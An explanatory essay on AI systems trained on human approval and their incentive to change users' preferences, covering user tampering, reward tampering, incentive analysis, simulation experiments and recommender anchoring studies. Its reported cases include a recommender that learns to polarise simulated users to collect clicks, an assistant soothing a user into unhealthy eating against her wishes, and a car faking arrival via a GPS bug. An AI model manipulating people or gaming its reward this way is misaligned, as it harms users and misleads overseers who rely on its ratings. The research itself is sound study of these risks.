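# When a person's approval is both the measure and the goal: AI systems that change the people they serve

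## What is different when a person's approval is both the measure and the goal?

Many AI systems learn from the reactions of the people who use them. A recommender system, the software that picks the next video or article on a media platform, learns from clicks and likes. Companies train chat assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers. These reactions measure how well the system is working. In some uses they also come close to being its purpose. A music service, for example, exists to play songs its listeners enjoy.

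When a person's approval is both the measure and the goal, a system can do well by offering something better or by changing the person so that what it already offers pleases them more. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use the term "user tampering" for one version of the second approach, in which a recommender changes a user's interests or opinions to increase later engagement.

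The *reading* is the recorded signal of approval, such as a click, a star rating or a thumbs-up. The *target* is what the reading should track. In many systems the target is some fact about the world, but in the most difficult cases it is the person's own satisfaction.

### An ordinary proxy

Suppose a landlord must keep a flat at 20 degrees, and an inspector checks by reading the thermometer on the wall. The landlord could heat the flat, but it is cheaper to hold a lighter under the thermometer for a minute before the inspector arrives. The thermometer then shows 20 while the room stays cold. Because the lighter heated only the thermometer, anyone who doubts the reading can still check the room's temperature with a second one.

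A *proxy* is a measure that stands in for something harder to observe. For example, Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that we care about education but measure test scores, and care about health but count steps. Goodhart's law is the observation that proxies tend to fail once people base decisions on them. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the ways this happens. The landlord's trick is what they call metric manipulation, where somebody sets the measure directly without advancing the goal. Their own example is a teacher who alters grades without improving anyone's learning.

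Neth assumes a true utility function that can be as complicated as one likes but does not change while someone maximises the proxy. The temperature of a room is a target of this sort. However bad the proxy gets, there is a definite gap between it and the target, which somebody could measure with enough effort.

### Four routes to a better rating

Now let the target be a person's satisfaction. A diner eats regularly at one restaurant and fills in a survey card after each meal. Satisfaction follows a simple rule:

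satisfaction = quality − expectation

Expectation here means the standard to which the diner holds the food. Marketing researchers have used similar formulas for decades, and some laboratory work supports the idea behind them. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) cites studies that link momentary happiness to the difference between the reward people get and the reward they predicted. In the paper's own experiment, however, happiness followed surprises about how likely a reward was, which the subjects had to learn. The rule is therefore a simplification, but the argument doesn't need a more accurate rule.

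A diner expects a meal of quality 8 and gets one of quality 6. Their satisfaction is −2, and they honestly write −2 on the card. The owner wants the card to show +1.

The owner could cook better. A meal of quality 9 gives 9 − 8 = +1. The owner could instead falsify the survey by changing −2 to +1, but the diner would be just as dissatisfied and would say so if asked. The owner could also deceive the diner about the food, passing off farmed fish as a rare wild catch, so that the diner mistakes a meal of quality 6 for a 9 and writes +1. Finally, the owner could lower the diner's expectation to 5, perhaps by serving mediocre dinners for a few months. The same meal of quality 6 would then give 6 − 5 = +1.

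| Route | Quality of the meal | Expectation | Reading | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 6 | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| Cook better | 9 | 8 | +1 | +1 |
| Falsify the survey | 6 | 8 | +1 | −2 |
| Deceive the diner | 6 (diner believes 9) | 8 | +1 | −2 |
| Lower the expectation | 6 | 5 | +1 | +1 |

In the deception row, reading and target differ because the diner's pleasure depends on a false belief about the fish, and learning the truth would bring the rating back to −2. If the target were only the feeling, they would agree in that row too, since the deceived diner did feel pleased. Disclosure would not change the rating of the diner whose expectation has fallen to 5, because that diner already knows exactly what is on the plate and likes it well enough.

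An auditor who compares the cards with the diner's satisfaction will catch the falsified survey, and will also catch the deception if the audit includes the fish. Better cooking and lowered expectations will both pass, since each produces the same card scores and the same satisfaction. To tell them apart, the auditor has to examine the kitchen or the diner's history. Even finding that the diner's expectation fell from 8 to 5 does not show that anyone is at fault, because people's standards change for many reasons, and the auditor would still not know whether this diner is better off.

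Goodhart's law fits this case awkwardly. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal to collapse. After the owner has lowered the diner's expectation, the cards still track satisfaction as closely as before. They no longer track the quality of the food, but that is a failure only for someone whose goal was good food all along.

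Health researchers have long faced a version of this problem, because patients with life-threatening diseases sometimes report a stable or even improving quality of life. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, separate the observed change, in the questionnaire score, from the target change, in the quality of life itself. They call it a "response shift" when the target change does not fully explain the observed one. For example, a patient rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, suffers the far worse pain of renal colic, and then rates the back pain at 3, although it has not changed. Vanier and colleagues do not count it as a response shift when a patient adapts to an illness and lives better, since the target itself has changed. The diner with lowered expectations resembles the patient who has adapted. They also note that self-reports have no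 external standard of known accuracy, so the respondent is the standard.

The "then-test", one of the field's older techniques, shows how hard it is to separate a changed scale from a changed person. After a treatment, researchers ask people to rate how they are now and to rate again how they were before, so that both ratings come from the same frame of mind. The diner who now expects 5 would rate both the old meal and the new one +1, which correctly suggests that the kitchen has not improved. But the researchers who devised the test in 1979 took a jump in the rating of the past, here from −2 to +1, as a sign that people's internal yardstick had moved. That diagnosis would be wrong, or at least incomplete, for the diner, whose satisfaction with such a meal really has changed. The test also relies on memory, which has biases of its own.

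### The person's state

The restaurant's action affects the outcome, which is the meal on the table. It can also affect the person's state, written θ (the Greek letter theta), which covers everything in them that affects how they evaluate things at a given time, including preferences, beliefs and mood. The outcome and θ together determine the target. θ also affects the reading, partly through the person's satisfaction and partly through habits such as how generously they use a scale. An action that changes θ therefore changes both the reading and the target, while the heat of the landlord's lighter changes only the reading.

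Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use θ in this sense and attach it to the evaluation itself. In a simplified form of their notation, R_θ(outcome) is the rating that a person in state θ gives to an outcome. In the restaurant, θ is the diner's expectation, so the same meal can sincerely be rated R_8(6) = −2 or R_5(6) = +1. Better cooking changes the number in the brackets, and lowering the expectation changes the subscript. An owner who did both would reach R_5(9) = +4, but the rating alone would not show how much of it came from better cooking. Unlike a satisfaction score, the notation also shows that the diner of a few months ago would still give tonight's meal −2.

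In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about health leads to higher satisfaction than constantly encouraging good habits, so it soothes her and supports her in eating badly. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although she might have found this outcome horrifying at the start.

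### What the machine is maximising

The example depends on how such an assistant learns. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns from experience to choose actions that bring a high total *reward*, a number it receives along the way. The program's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward. For a recommender, the reward is typically some form of engagement, such as a click.

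*Training on human ratings* adds a stage between people's approval and the assistant's behaviour. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the usual steps. People rank several answers to a prompt, and developers combine the rankings when more than one person judged the same answers. Developers then use the rankings to build a reward model, a program that can score any possible answer. Reinforcement learning shifts the assistant towards answers that score well.

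It also matters how many future steps training takes into account, a number called the *optimisation horizon*. If a program ran the restaurant with a horizon of one meal, it would be *myopic*, and only tonight's card would count. With a horizon of fifty meals, next month's cards would also count, and so would the effect of tonight's dinner on the diner's expectations.

The AI safety literature already had names for two of the owner's tricks. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish the intended reward, which fits the task the designers wanted done, from the observed reward, which the program receives. A program tampers with the reward function when it interferes with the code that computes its reward, or with that code's output. This is the counterpart of rewriting the card. A program can also corrupt the information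 that goes into the code, which is close to what the owner does with the fish. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination and stops driving.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that changing the user differs from tampering with the reward function. On a media platform, the reward function is a fixed rule that turns clicks or likes into points, and the recommender does not alter it. The user is part of the environment in which the recommender acts, and the recommendations change how likely the user is to click. The known remedies for reward-function tampering also rely on an intended setting that stays the same whatever the program does. On a media platform, the equivalent of that setting is the user's interests, which the recommendations can change.

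One reply is to define the target so that manipulation can't change it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses a personal assistant that might make its user dependent on addictive games, because such a user's preferences are easier to predict and so easier to satisfy. The paper defines the true reward by the user's idealised preferences "prior to any manipulation". Under that definition, lowering the diner's expectation does leave a gap between the card, which shows +1, and the true score, which is still R_8(6) = −2. This works well in a simulator, where the designers write down the true reward. With real people, somebody must first decide which changes count as manipulation, and they can't determine that from the card or the diner's sincere satisfaction.

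### Approval as evidence and approval as aim

This difficulty doesn't arise when approval is only evidence of success. If a programmer grading computer code passes a broken program, a test can reveal the mistake. As with the thermometer, an AI system might win the grader over with confident comments in the code, but the program would still be broken. A listener's enjoyment of a song, however, is itself the goal, and no test of the song could show that the listener was wrong to enjoy it. A service that changes the listener's taste therefore changes what counts as success.

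Coyne draws a related distinction among the roles that raters can play in training. Their judgements are sometimes evidence of a fact and sometimes carry authority, meaning that developers have reason to follow them because of who the raters are, for instance a representative sample of the public. Authority is different from enjoyment, since a panel may have the right to settle a question even if the answer pleases nobody. But whether a rating carries authority or reports enjoyment, no outside fact can overrule it.

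For Coyne, the appropriate role depends on the standard behind the question. The correct dose of a medicine doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but whether an expression is offensive depends on what a community thinks, and there Coyne treats ratings as evidence of the community's views. But a system with enough users could shift those views, and the ratings would then be accurate evidence of views the system had helped to form.

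Many real ratings mix evidence and aim in a single number. In instructions quoted by Coyne, OpenAI told the raters of an early model to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without specifying whose standard of each to apply. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers from 21 language models, which 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. The participants also scored how much various qualities had mattered in choosing their favourite answer. On average they gave factuality 79 out of 100, fluency 83 and values 67, so a judgement about the world and a judgement of taste went into the same choice.

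Among answers to the same prompt, ratings were associated with length, formatting and refusal language at least as closely as with the text features the researchers had designed to represent the surveyed qualities. These are correlations, and the designed features were rough stand-ins, so the finding does not show that people care more about length than about truth. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were.

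Suppose a user gives 90 out of 100 to an answer about sleeping pills. If months of earlier conversations have made the user fonder of a warm and confident tone, some of the 90 points come from that fondness. A pharmacist can check the dose in the answer but has nothing to check the fondness against, and the score does not show how many points the fondness added.

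## Why would a system that seeks approval learn to change the person?

The restaurant owner lowered the diner's expectation on purpose, but a recommender can learn to do much the same to its users without anyone planning it, because training favours whatever raises the reward. The risk depends on whether the system's actions can affect its reward by changing the person, and on how much weight training gives to future rewards.

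### Paths through the person

A *causal influence diagram* shows a decision problem with arrows running from causes to their effects. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its reward and circles for everything else that matters. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw one for a recommender that chooses a series of posts and earns reward for clicks. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, since people click on what suits them. The posts also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks. Posts that stir strong emotions could raise the click rate through this second route, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

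The test for an incentive is whether a path follows the arrows from the decision, through the thing in question, to the reward. If one does, the system may have what Everitt and colleagues call an *instrumental control incentive*, a reason to control that thing as a means to reward. The definition behind the test relies on a hypothetical comparison. Suppose a recommender does best by showing a user gardening posts, and the user clicks on 3 in every 10. Now suppose the user sees the same gardening posts but holds the opinions that a week of angry political posts would have produced. If the click rate would differ, the choice of posts can affect the reward through the user's opinions alone.

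The test is provably exact for problems with a single decision. If the drawing has no path, the system has no incentive, whatever the numbers behind the arrows. A path means that at least one set of numbers that fits the drawing gives the system an incentive, but others may not. For example, a recommender gains nothing by changing its users' opinions if those opinions don't affect how often they click. The drawing also cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, and its accuracy is limited by its author's knowledge of what causes what.

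An earlier version of the test, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), required only a path from the thing to the reward. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objected that this overstated a system's incentives, because it included events that the system could not bring about. For example, the opinions a user held before seeing any posts affect the clicks, and a recommender would earn more reward if it could choose them, but nothing it shows can change them. The test therefore now requires the path to start at the system's decision.

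Harmless influence can follow the same path as harmful influence. In *An investigation into when agents may be incentivized*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a person's beliefs change when the system makes a convincing argument, or when the person sees through an open door what is in the next room.

Kasirzadeh and Evans extend the diagram over time. They imagine two students who each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, yet the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a circle for interests that are missing from the records, which are part of the person's state θ. A path then runs from today's recommendation to tomorrow's interests, then to tomorrow's clicks and tomorrow's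 reward.

They call user tampering *learnable* when the recommender can affect the user's interests and would get more reward by doing so. A recommender *exploits* user tampering when, in at least one situation, its policy recommends something that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on those interests. A recommender can exploit tampering only if it is learnable, but even then it may not find the connection, because training is too short, the learner is too simple, or the reward comes too late.

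### How a change of training can expose an incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how a learner that ignores such a connection can begin to use it. *Auto-induced distributional shift* means a change in a learning system's data that its own behaviour causes. If a crash predictor trained in summer is used in snow, its data have shifted, but the predictor did not cause the snow. A collision alarm that helps drivers avoid crashes causes a welcome shift. A news recommender can cause a preference shift by changing what its readers want. It can also shift its data without changing anyone's preferences, by driving some readers away until those who remain are easy to predict.

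Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *hidden* if the learner would not pick up that behaviour more often than chance, even with ample capacity and training, and *revealed* if it would. A learner *pursues* the incentive when it actually behaves that way. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive through bad luck or weak training, so the researchers built very simple tests in which they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive that training revealed.

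One test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game about cooperation, so that a learner plays against its own previous move. The learner's reward at each step depends on that move and its current one.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward at the current step by 1/2 and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. Steady cooperation therefore averages 0 per step and steady defection −1/2. Cooperating gives up reward now for more later, like serving months of mediocre dinners to lower a diner's expectations. The researchers set the horizon to one step, so only the current reward counts and the learner should defect every time. If it mostly cooperates, something in the training has revealed an incentive that the short horizon was supposed to hide.

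Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. The researchers then added *population-based training* without changing the rewards. In this procedure, many learners run side by side, and at regular intervals the worst-scoring fifth are replaced with copies from the best-scoring fifth and the learners' settings are randomly changed. With large populations and short intervals, learners often cooperated. Each learner still optimized only one step ahead, but those that had cooperated on the previous step tended to score better at selection, so they were more likely to be copied.

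A second test gave the same result in a prediction task rather than a game. The learner had to guess two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best guess was zero for both. Guessing above 0.5 for one number added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error, but it made the other number perfectly predictable at the next step. Ordinary training produced learners that guessed zero, while population-based training often produced learners that accepted more error now for an easier task later.

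Longer-term selection only partly explained the cooperation, which appeared even when selection took place after every step. The researchers suspected that a learner could also be misled by its own consistency, and tested this with Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action brings, again with a horizon of one step. A learner that mostly repeats itself sees many cases of cooperating after cooperating, which earn 0, and of defecting after defecting, which earn −1/2. Its averages can make cooperation look as good as defection, although defecting would have earned more at every step. With a favourable start, which included one invented memory of defecting for −1/2, the learner settled on cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without such a start, it always learned to defect.

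In the proposed remedy, *context swapping*, each learner acts in one copy of the environment, receives its reward and moves to another copy before the next step. A learner that cooperates still gets less reward at that step, but the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours cooperation. In both tests, this cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, where cooperation still reached 20 per cent. Context swapping also stopped the Q-learning runs from settling on cooperation.

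The remedy did much worse in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing a reader type an article always increased its interest in that topic, and readers came back more often if they liked what they saw. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but readers' interests also shifted faster and further, and the mix of reader types changed faster. The readership usually shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps.

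Part of that drift would have happened under any training, because the researchers had programmed it into the readers. They therefore also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training below 60 per cent accuracy and more above it. One would expect this pattern if only fairly capable recommenders can detect the opportunity. The pattern held only when the readership changed faster than individual interests.

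Context swapping had no significant effect on the drift here. The researchers think it does not suit this setting because the copies of the news service diverge over time, so a learner that moves between them meets different readers, for whom different recommendations are best. A real platform would face the same difficulty because users' histories are not interchangeable.

The experiments also suggest a risk outside population-based training. A company might train several recommenders to look one step ahead, then keep the one with the best figures after three months. That choice favors recommenders for their effects over three months, even though none was trained to plan that far ahead.

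### A recommender that polarises simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans gave the learner a long horizon from the start. Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user in each episode, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Its reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Its inputs include how often it has recommended each source and how many clicks each has received, but not the user's opinions, which are represented as three probabilities of clicking, one for each source.

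| Simulated user | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The researchers built polarisation into these users. When a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users, but not to the centrist. It draws on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation on social media, though Kasirzadeh and Evans describe the rule as greatly simplified.

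A recommender would use this rule because losing some clicks now can bring more clicks later. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one lowers the expected clicks by 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.1. Suppose, for illustration, that the factor is 1.1. The probability of a click on each later left-wing article then rises from 0.40 to 0.44, so eight more left-wing articles make up the loss. The recommender therefore benefits from showing the right-wing article early in an episode of 30 recommendations, but not near the end, when too few recommendations remain.

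The trained policy followed this timing. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with Q-learning, then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes for each of the five users. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode showing centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the users' leanings. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which the users now liked more, and collected their clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist, whose opinions could not change, received articles that matched their existing taste. The same sequence of profiling users, polarising them and then collecting clicks appeared with users who were not in the training data, including some with more extreme views.

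The centrist's case is good evidence that the policy responds to the effect of its recommendations and does not simply show everyone opposing articles. It is less clear how much the policy gains by polarising users. A much cruder recommender, which chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stayed with the most successful one, achieved similar totals. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising policy even though an alternative did nearly as well. However, about a third of the cruder recommender's random recommendations came from the opposing source, so it also slightly polarised left- and right-wing users. The comparison therefore does not show how well a recommender would do without any polarisation.

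So if users have a weakness, a standard learning method can find and use it without being told about it. It takes evidence from real users to show whether people react to recommendations in this way.

### When influencing Bob pays

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob initially hates such content, and rates seeing it −100 and being left alone +10. Seeing it once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates every further viewing +100. If the system stops showing it, he returns to his original outlook.

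The system's reward at each step is the rating given by Bob as he is at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the *real-time reward*. They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks pursue something close to it, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

| Steps counted | Total if the system always influences Bob | Total if it does nothing |
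|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | +100 | 30 |

With a horizon of one or two steps, the best policy is to leave Bob alone. With three or more, it is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. The rows of the table differ only in the number of steps that count.

One could object that the original Bob's rating wasn't low enough. If becoming a conspiracy theorist for years is so terrible, he should have rated the first dose −10,000, and influencing him would no longer raise the total over any short run. Carroll and colleagues reply that the influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings to outweigh the original Bob's, and the original Bob could respond in turn, without end. They also point out that adding the ratings assumes that −100 from one Bob and +100 from the other are on the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. Even if the total doesn't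 measure what is good for Bob, a system trained on it will still pursue it. Which Bob the system ought to serve is a separate question.

To say exactly when a system has an incentive to influence someone, Carroll and colleagues compare it with an *inaction policy*, which always does nothing. Under that policy Bob's state would still develop in some way, perhaps partly by chance, and this natural development is the baseline. A policy influences Bob if his state develops differently under it. An objective creates an *incentive to influence* if every policy that is best by that objective influences him. In symbols, with π\* for any best policy and π_noop for inaction:

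P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π\*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

By this definition the real-time reward creates an incentive to influence Bob at a horizon of three steps, but not at one or two.

The definition is broader than the path test because it includes side effects. Suppose a system earns reward purely for behaving at random. Its reward does not depend on anyone's state, so the diagram has no path through the person. Its random behaviour may still change people, and if every best policy does so, Carroll and colleagues count an incentive to influence. They chose the broader definition because unplanned changes can be harmful. The definition also requires someone to decide what counts as doing nothing. A news feed has to show something, and in one example they treat ordinary news as inaction, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

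Their first theorem generalises Bob's case. It assumes a person with two possible states, a world without chance, and one action that permanently moves the person from the first state to the second. If some policy earns a higher average reward per step from the changed person than any policy can earn from the unchanged one, then every best policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough.

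The reasoning is that changing the person loses a fixed amount of reward once but gains some at every later step, so even a small gain per step eventually makes up for the loss. A change that loses 5 clicks and then gains a hundredth of a click per recommendation breaks even after 500 recommendations. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he can change back, but the arithmetic is similar. Influencing him lowers the reward by 110 at the first step (−100 instead of +10) and raises it by 90 at each later step (+100 instead of +10), so two later steps are enough to make up for the loss.

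Many training methods also apply a *discount factor*, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Only severe discounting can remove an incentive whose benefits arrive slowly. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a factor of 0.999, at which a click 30 steps away still counts for 97 per cent of a click now. If the run had no end, influencing Bob would earn the system more discounted reward than not influencing him at any factor above 0.55.

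### What a longer or shorter horizon can fix

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a longer horizon is safer, although the theorem might suggest that short horizons always are. A news service can show a reader ordinary news or clickbait. A trusting reader is more likely to click on clickbait, but then becomes disillusioned and clicks less on the next item. Suppose, for illustration, that clickbait earns 8 from a trusting reader and ordinary news earns 5, while a disillusioned reader gives 1 to the next item of either kind. A service that counts only one step chooses clickbait. Over two steps, starting with clickbait earns 8 + 1 = 9, while starting with ordinary news earns at least 5 + 5 = 10. A service that looks two steps ahead before every choice will therefore keep to ordinary news.

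The one-step service does not gain from the reader's disillusionment, because the reader loses trust after the only click the service counts. Under the path test, it therefore has no incentive to control the reader's trust. It does have an incentive to influence the reader under the broader definition, since the best one-step policy leaves the reader in a different state than ordinary news would have.

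Recommender designers have often wanted longer horizons for this reason. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored them partly to avoid clickbait, with some success. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) warns that recommenders focused only on immediate clicks or watch time often damage long-term satisfaction and trust. It also describes ways to estimate a recommendation's value over a longer period.

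A longer horizon helps only when the harm eventually lowers the reward. Disillusioned readers click less, so a service that looks far enough ahead will avoid disillusioning them. But Bob gives higher ratings after his conversion, so looking further ahead gives the system no reason to avoid converting him. Extending the horizon therefore discourages changes that make people harder to please and encourages those that make them easier to please. It can also replace one problem with another. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical platform that lengthens its horizon to get rid of clickbait, which gives it a reason to build addictive habits that take many steps to form.

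As the horizon lengthens, the incentive to influence the person can appear and then disappear. In another of their constructed cases, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, and so on, falling by 1 each step as its effect wears off. Influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but unprofitable from two to five, best from six to fifteen, and unprofitable again from sixteen onwards. A designer who tested only horizons of five and twenty steps would find no incentive at either and could easily miss the incentive at horizons between them.

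Shortening the horizon prevents a system from learning strategies that need more steps than the horizon covers, and it can remove the incentive for slow ones. But it also rules out useful strategies, such as teaching someone a difficult idea over many lessons. Tests by Krueger and colleagues also show that a system can behave as if it looked further ahead than its designers intended.

A system could also learn to change the person within a single step. *MONA* (2025), a paper on a training method that rewards each action by itself, defines a step as ending with a reward or with a response from the environment that the policy could react to. By that definition, a long answer from a chat assistant can be a single step, and a persuasive one can change the reader before the reader rates it. If the first dose of conspiracy content changed Bob before he rated it, that dose would earn +100 instead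 of −100, and influencing him would be the best policy even with a horizon of one step.

A platform that could both serve clickbait and convert people like Bob would do neither only if its horizon were long enough to include the loss of trust but too short to make conversion worthwhile. With the numbers used here, that horizon is exactly two steps. But if readers took three more articles to lose their trust, no horizon would work, because the platform would have to count at least four steps to include that loss, and converting Bob is worthwhile from three steps onwards.

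## Do recommender systems change what their users want?

Unlike simulations, studies of real users can show whether recommendations change people, but the studies differ in what they measure. Some record the ratings people give, some the items they choose, and some the attitudes or feelings they report. A few try to measure lasting preferences, meaning what people want once the influence has stopped.

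A recommender system can change what people choose without changing what they like. Suppose a streaming service moves crime dramas to the top of a viewer's home page, and the viewer watches more of them, perhaps only because they are now easier to find. To test whether the viewer's taste has changed, the service would have to restore the old page and compare this viewer's choices with those of similar viewers who had the old page throughout. Few experiments include this comparison.

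### Ratings that follow a displayed number

Many services show users a prediction of how much they will like an item. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues asked people to re-rate some films. When people saw no prediction, they mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When they saw a false prediction one point above or below their earlier rating, their new ratings tended to shift toward it.

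These people had seen the films some time ago, so the displayed number may have filled a gap in memory. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues removed that possibility by collecting ratings straight after viewing. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Most also saw a predicted rating that supposedly came from a recommender but had been set by the researchers at 1.5 or 4.5.

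| When the prediction appeared | Mean rating, prediction of 1.5 | Mean rating, prediction of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system described as still in early development | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 stars on average. Among those who saw an ordinary prediction before the episode, people shown the high number rated it an average of 0.70 stars higher than people shown the low one. That is 0.71 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect by the usual conventions. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. People start from a number they have been given and adjust too little away from it.

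The timing of the prediction helps to show whether people enjoyed the episode more or only gave it a higher rating. A prediction shown after the episode cannot change the experience of watching it, yet it moved ratings by 0.55 stars. Adomavicius and colleagues therefore think that anchoring happens mainly when people choose their rating. But with only about 30 people in each group, the data are too imprecise to rule out that a prediction shown beforehand has an effect half a star larger than one shown afterwards, so predictions may also change enjoyment somewhat.

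The bottom row shows that when people heard the system was at an early stage, the difference between the effects of high and low predictions was no longer statistically significant. This counts against the idea that any number on the screen would sway them. They seem to have treated the prediction partly as information and given it less weight when they had less reason to trust it.

A second experiment used a working recommender and 197 new participants, who watched shows they had not seen before. Participants saw either the real prediction, a prediction raised by 1.5 stars, a prediction lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. Raised predictions led to ratings about half a star higher than lowered ones (0.53 standard deviations). Showing the real prediction made no difference compared with showing none.

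In a third study, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that the researchers had shifted by various amounts. On average, each extra star in the prediction added 0.35 stars to the rating, according to *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors*, a set of slides by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues. The journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), likewise describes the effect as continuous and linear.

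Such an effect can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would give a film 3 stars if left alone, and the site predicts 4. If the rating moves 0.35 stars toward the prediction for each star of difference, the viewer gives the film 3.35, and the site's error appears to be 0.65 instead of 1. The prediction was no better, and the viewer may not have enjoyed the film any more than they otherwise would have. The biased rating then becomes part of the data the site learns from.

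Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that graphical displays of predicted ratings biased users' own ratings less than numerical ones, but no design removed the bias. One cause is that the prediction and the rating use the same scale, which makes the number easy to carry over. It cannot be the only cause, because predictions also affect how much people will pay for a song. Each extra star in a recommendation raised that amount by 10 to 15 per cent, according to the Carlson School, the business school where some of these researchers work.

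These experiments recorded people's answers within a session but did not track whether participants who gave the sitcom an inflated rating later watched more of it.

### Choices that follow the menu

Recommendations can affect choices even when they are not based on any information about the person. In two online studies in *Workshop INTRS 2016* (2016), participants received either a random recommendation or none, and the features of the recommended item biased what they chose.

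Useful recommendations can also change people's choices by changing their beliefs, without changing their preferences. In *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022), Aridor and colleagues randomly varied which films were recommended on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run for research, and asked people what they expected of films before watching them. Recommendations shifted people's expectations and, through them, what people watched. Someone who learns that a dull-looking thriller is very good may watch it without liking thrillers any more than before.

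Later data from the same site suggest that people have tastes of their own that the recommender only partly captures. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, used 551 cases in which a member guessed how they would rate an unseen film and then rated it at least a day later. The guesses correlated at 0.69 with the later ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions. Some members also guessed their ratings for films they had rated years earlier but now reported not having seen. Those guesses correlated at 0.67 with the old ratings, which the guesses could not have influenced. Stable taste would explain this, although part of the match must arise because some films are generally better liked than others.

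The largest study of choice here comes from Netflix. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) modelled the viewing of about two million US users over 35 days in early 2025. In the model, a title's appeal on a given day combines how well it matches the user's taste, inferred from past viewing, with a bonus for appearing in a prominent place on the home page. A title can therefore gain viewers from a better position without any change in users' tastes.

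To check the model, Netflix ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, it showed one category of titles, such as films or unscripted shows, more often and other titles less often. The researchers measured which titles people switched to when the ones they would have watched became less visible, and how many people didn't watch Netflix at all that day. The model's predictions of these changes had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured changes.

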